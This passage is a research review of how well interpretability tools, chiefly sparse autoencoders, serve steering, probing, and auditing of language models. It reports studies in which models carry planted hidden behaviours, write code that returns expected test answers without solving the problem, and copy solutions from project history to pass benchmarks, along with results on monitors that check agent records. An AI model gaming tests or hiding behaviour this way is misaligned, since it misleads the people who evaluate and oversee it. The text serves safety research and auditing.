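This result suggests that a measure of what a latent fires on can predict steering, at least for the few latents that best match a human label. These latents were selected from autoencoders with 131,000 latents, so the result is weak evidence about a typical one. Jørgensen and Hansen also found that very sparse autoencoders steered no better than less sparse ones, which they present as a contrast with Wang and colleagues. The two findings are compatible, because the table above shows how sparsity relates to how well interpretability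 scores predict steering scores, and an autoencoder can steer well whether or not its interpretability score predicted it.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

*AxBench* (Wu and colleagues) compared autoencoders with other ways of steering a model. Asking the model to include the concept scored 0.894 on a scale from 0 to 2, while autoencoders scored 0.165. The paper also tested how well each method detects a concept in a text. DiffMean, which subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, had an average AUROC of 0.942, compared with 0.695 for autoencoders.

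DiffMean gets labelled examples of each concept, while autoencoders depend on automatic labels, as they normally do in practice. Wu and colleagues found that methods that detected concepts better did not always steer better. This is another reason to expect any score that tests where a latent fires to agree only weakly with steering performance.

Jørgensen and Hansen reported that their autoencoders steered models almost as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, but they took LoRA's score from *AxBench*, which used different concepts. Prompting scored higher on their simple tags than on the *AxBench* concepts, and LoRA might have too. Prompting still beat their autoencoders, though they consider it an almost unfair competitor because developers train language models to follow instructions.

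Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested probing on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. They expected autoencoders to help most when data are poor, because a probe that uses a few meaningful latents has less opportunity to learn accidental patterns. They therefore varied four conditions:

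- the number of training examples, from 2 to 1,024;
- the balance between the two answers, from 5% to 95%;
- the share of wrong labels, up to 50%;
- the kind of text, for example by training on English and testing on another language.

For the first two conditions, they compared two imagined researchers, one with only ordinary probes and one who could also use probes on autoencoder latents. Each tried several kinds of probe, kept the one that did best on validation data, and then used it on new data. With plenty of balanced data, the second researcher chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks and did slightly worse on average. An extra option can make results worse if it does best on the validation data by luck. Autoencoders gave no meaningful average advantage with few examples or unbalanced answers either.

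Validation data are misleading when labels are wrong or the kind of text changes, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared a single autoencoder probe with logistic regression. The autoencoder probe did worse on average in both conditions. When the task was to detect the phrase "living room", a latent accurately labelled "mentions of living rooms" had an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it did not fire on the French phrase. A standard auto-interpretation test on English text would probably give this latent an excellent score.

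The choice of baseline also changed the result. When Kantamneni and colleagues used each latent's value on the last token, the autoencoder probes did better than the baseline on 2.2% of 60 tasks. Using each latent's highest value anywhere in the text raised that share to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% when they also let an ordinary probe use the whole text. A researcher who improved only the autoencoder probes could have reported substantial progress.

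Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, got similar results on a task closer to safety. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to recognise requests for harmful help, then tested them on new datasets with harmful requests that looked harmless and harmless ones that looked harmful. An ordinary linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.999 on the new data, although they had expected a probe on a few latents to cope better with the change. Probes on single latents did worse, and probes on five or more came close but usually scored slightly lower.

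They also measured how much useful information the autoencoder loses. When the test data resembled the training data, a linear probe trained on the reconstructed activations did almost as well as one trained on the originals, with a loss of 0.002. On the new datasets the loss was 0.048. A small reconstruction error can therefore matter considerably more on unfamiliar data than on familiar data, and a single figure for explained variance would not show the difference.

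### Were these the right tasks?

Samuel Marks disagreed with the team's interpretation of the probing experiments. He argued that even a perfect autoencoder, with a clear latent for every concept in the model, might not produce probes that generalise better than ordinary ones. The experiments test whether classifiers work better when they depend on only a few understandable concepts, not whether autoencoders find those concepts. He thought a fair test of interpretability would have a person read the latents and decide which ones the classifier may use.

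Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something similar with language models in place of the person. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote explanations of the eight latents most useful for each of three tasks, and OpenAI's o1 ranked them by relevance. Keeping only the most relevant latent improved AUROC on the new kind of text by 0.024 in one task and 0.052 in another. These gains were much smaller than the losses from the change of text, so irrelevant latents were not the main cause of those losses. One problem was a relevant latent that responded only to English. The test covered only three tasks, however.

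Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that more than one experiment had changed the team's mind. The team had also seen failures on other tasks and many known faults in autoencoders, and the few successes seemed contrived or were in discovery. He added that people care about recognising harmful requests, so it counts against autoencoders if linear probes can do this and autoencoders can't. He argued that good uses for autoencoders should be easier to find if they were a great advance.

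Marks accepted many of these points. But if a method that uses no interpretability beats autoencoders, he thinks this should lower expectations of interpretability in general, including whatever replaces autoencoders. He also estimated that only about 35% of interpretability's expected value lies in finding problems nobody anticipated. He expects more value from cases where people know what they want to remove from a model's reasoning but have no data that isolate it. For example, a model might answer with what the user believes instead of what the model represents as true, and the two might match in all the available data.

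Another participant asked whether this would happen in practice, given that researchers could put the same effort into creating the missing data. The disagreement depends largely on that question, and neither probing study answers it, because both used labelled data for the target concept.

### Discovering concepts nobody has labelled

Both sides expect autoencoders to be more useful for suggesting hypotheses. *Position* (2025) argues for this use. It acknowledges that simpler methods often work better than autoencoders when the concept is known in advance, but argues that they are less suited to listing unknown concepts.

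A researcher who wants to know why some product reviews get more votes than others can use a program to find the latents whose activity best predicts the votes, then read the explanations of those latents. In the experiments that *Position* cites, this approach produced more statistically significant hypotheses than the alternatives, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

Autoencoders were also most useful in the probing studies for inspecting data. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks. Only the harmless requests in their data contained questions, so a probe could have learned to detect punctuation instead of harm. They corrected this and other formatting differences before training the probes. This also helped the linear probes, which might have done worse without the autoencoder.

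Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar fault in a collection of texts by people and by ChatGPT. A latent that fires mostly on punctuation could distinguish the human texts from the ChatGPT texts with an AUROC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop. They then found the same fault without an autoencoder by applying an ordinary probe to a large body of text and looking at where it responded most strongly. An autoencoder may still be more convenient, since researchers can look up existing explanations of its latents.

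Discovery depends more on accurate explanations than probing does, because a probe can use a latent that nobody understands. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that recognised places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, although its automatic explanation was "names of researchers and scientific authors". A researcher searching a list of explanations for an interesting concept would probably have skipped this latent. Auto-interpretation scores might therefore predict success at discovery better than success at probing, but neither these studies nor the experiments in *Position* compare how autoencoders with higher and lower scores perform on a discovery task.

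### Finding planted behaviours

*AuditBench* tests whether an investigator can find hidden behaviours that were planted in 56 models, so the right answers are known. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 896 investigations with each tool, 16 per model. Their investigator agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, found the planted behaviour in 35.5% of investigations when it could only chat with the model. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. This tool has a second language model write many varied inputs for the model under investigation and returns all the responses, without using the model's internals.

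The autoencoder tool helped little on any of the four types of model. It runs the model on 50 general questions, lists the 50 most active latents at each token with their automatic explanations, and leaves out the tokens whose latents have no common theme. As a group, tools that use a model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the type of model that was easiest to investigate, but lowered it by nearly four percentage points on the two types that concealed their behaviour best.

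The autoencoder clearly helped in one case, a model that was sceptical of AI regulation when asked about specific laws. The agent found this bias in only 1 of 16 attempts by chatting, but in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder. The list of latents included some for AI governance and criticism of government, so the agent asked about AI policy and noticed the bias. Sheshadri and colleagues chose this case because the tool made a difference, so it doesn't show how autoencoders usually perform. Three other tools did better on the same model, succeeding in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts.

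### Why useful output may not help

Running the agent hundreds of times is expensive, so Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools with two cheaper tests. Both examine a tool's output on its own, without an investigation:

- In the single-turn test, Claude Haiku 4.5 reads all the output at once and makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, which another language model marks in the same way as the agent's guesses.
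- In the strong-evidence test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 already knows the hidden behaviour and judges whether each piece of output would lead an investigator to it. A tool succeeds on a model if at least 10% of its output passes.

The strong-evidence test is easier because the judge knows what to look for. For example, one model wrote code that gave the expected answers to particular tests without solving the problem. The latents reported from the autoencoder included one for the input and output formats of programming competitions. A judge who knows about the behaviour would find this an obvious clue, but an investigator who doesn't might think it just means that the model knows about programming.

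A tool can do well on these tests and still not help the agent, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. They say one cause is that agents often fail to use a good tool. Agents never called one of the simpler tools in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Noisy output can also distract them. Agents that received summaries of earlier automated tests questioned the model only about a third as often as agents without them, and half of the agents with summaries used their questions to follow up ideas from those summaries. Agents with the summaries succeeded 30.9% of the time overall, less often than agents with chat alone.

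The remaining cause is that it is much easier to recognise evidence for a known hypothesis than to think of the hypothesis. In the programming case, agents that had seen the relevant latent asked general questions about puzzles and code, and never checked for the specific trick. The same happened with plain text. One model became more and more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and although the summaries described this directly, the agents took it for flattery.

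Part of the gap for autoencoders may arise because the proxy tests used latents from a single question, while the agent received latents from 50. Sheshadri and colleagues also expect the gap to narrow as agents improve, and Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model that newer ones have overtaken. Even so, the gap is a reason to be cautious about proxies in general. The strong-evidence test is much closer to the real task than an auto-interpretation score is, because it concerns the same behaviour that the agent has to find, yet it does not reliably predict the agent's success.

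Human investigators might make better use of the same information, but there is little evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an earlier exercise in which three of four teams found a language model's hidden objective. Four teams are too few to show how much any one tool contributed. Marks, who worked on that exercise, later noted that semantic search, which finds texts by meaning, also worked well for investigating the training data. Such exercises are hard to repeat because people who have learned the answer can't take part again.

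### Counting what a person has to read

The most direct measure of how useful clusters of agent behaviour are is how much a person must read before finding a problem. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) measured this in *Hodoscope* for records of AI agents working on programming tasks. Their method looks for actions that are common in one group of records and uncommon in others, such as one model's records compared with those of several other models on the same tasks.

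A language model first summarises each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for why, leaving out names of files and projects. An embedding model turns the summaries into vectors, and another program places them on a two-dimensional map, where similar actions lie close together. For each point on the map, Hodoscope calculates

density difference = density of this group's actions − average density of the other groups' actions

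The difference is large where one group has many actions and the others have few. To decide what a person should read next, the program multiplies a weight based on this difference by the distance to the nearest action already on the list. Including the distance prevents the list from filling with near copies of the same action.

Zhong and colleagues tested the method on three collections in which some agents had cheated. In Commit0 and in one set of SWE-bench results, agents could copy the correct code from the project's history. ImpossibleBench consists of tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. Strict rules identified the actions that were clearly misbehaviour, and the score was the position of the first such action on the reading list, averaged over ten runs:

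| Method | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| HDBSCAN, a standard clustering method | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |

Hodoscope reduced the reading needed to find misbehaviour by a factor of 6 to 23 compared with random order. On ImpossibleBench, about 1.1% of actions were misbehaviour, so a person reading in random order would expect to go through about 90 to find one.

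The summaries mattered most on SWE-bench, where leaving them out moved the first misbehaviour from position 3 to position 31 on the reading list. Zhong and colleagues suspect that without summaries the embedding groups actions by project or tool instead of by what the agent was trying to do. The silhouette score could be high for either grouping, but the position of the first misbehaviour shows the difference.

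Ordinary clustering may not find hidden behaviours reliably. Zhong and colleagues used HDBSCAN to cluster the other groups' actions, then looked for actions in the target group that did not fit those clusters. They used the right answers to choose its minimum cluster size, which a real user could not do. The best size was 128 for Commit0, 256 for ImpossibleBench and 2 for SWE-bench, and on SWE-bench HDBSCAN still did worse than random order. One reason is that it also ranks isolated unusual actions highly, while the cheating formed a small but dense group of similar actions.

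Hodoscope also found a problem that nobody had reported. On Commit0, an unusual group of actions by MiniMax-M2.5 turned out to be copying from the project's history. After the benchmark's maintainers removed the history, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models each lost about 12 points. This discovery is better evidence of usefulness than any of the positions in the table, because the researchers didn't know the answer beforehand.

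The positions measure when a misbehaving action appears on the list, not when someone recognises it, which can be hard. Claude Opus 4.6 rated an agent's search through a project's history as routine until Zhong and colleagues gave it a report that explained the exploit. The method also needs a suitable group for comparison, and it can't help much if all groups misbehave equally often or if only one run misbehaves. All three collections contained misbehaviour concentrated in one group, so the savings would probably be smaller on records chosen without that knowledge.

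Accurate descriptions of what people find in this way can improve some automatic monitors but make others worse. Zhong and colleagues added six examples of cheating from Hodoscope to the instructions of language models that check agents' records. The AUROC of GPT-4o mini rose from 0.619 to 0.684, while that of GPT-5.4 mini fell from 0.967 to 0.926. The examples may have led the stronger model to look for those tricks and overlook others.

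### Links that remain untested

Auto-interpretation scores have been compared with success in steering, but no published study seems to have tested whether autoencoders with better reconstruction, more evenly used latents or higher auto-interpretation scores help an investigator find more hidden behaviours. *AuditBench* can't answer this because it used only one autoencoder. Its poor results might come from that autoencoder, the explanations of its latents, the way the tool selects them, or the agent.

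Testing the link between scores and success would mean repeating the investigations with several autoencoders for the same language model. Each autoencoder would need another 896 runs, and a correlation across ten of them would still be uncertain. The less demanding tests of a tool's output could narrow down the candidates, but a researcher would still have to check the remaining ones with the agent, since output that contains good evidence doesn't always lead the agent to a correct answer.

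The equivalent test for clusters would be easier. Researchers could group the same agent records in many ways and, for each grouping, calculate the silhouette score and usage balance, then count how many actions a person would have to read to find the first misbehaviour. Zhong and colleagues already have the records and the rules that identify cheating, but they don't report either score. In the SWE-bench records, only 79 of 4,006 actions were searches of the project's history, so usage balance would probably be a poor predictor there.
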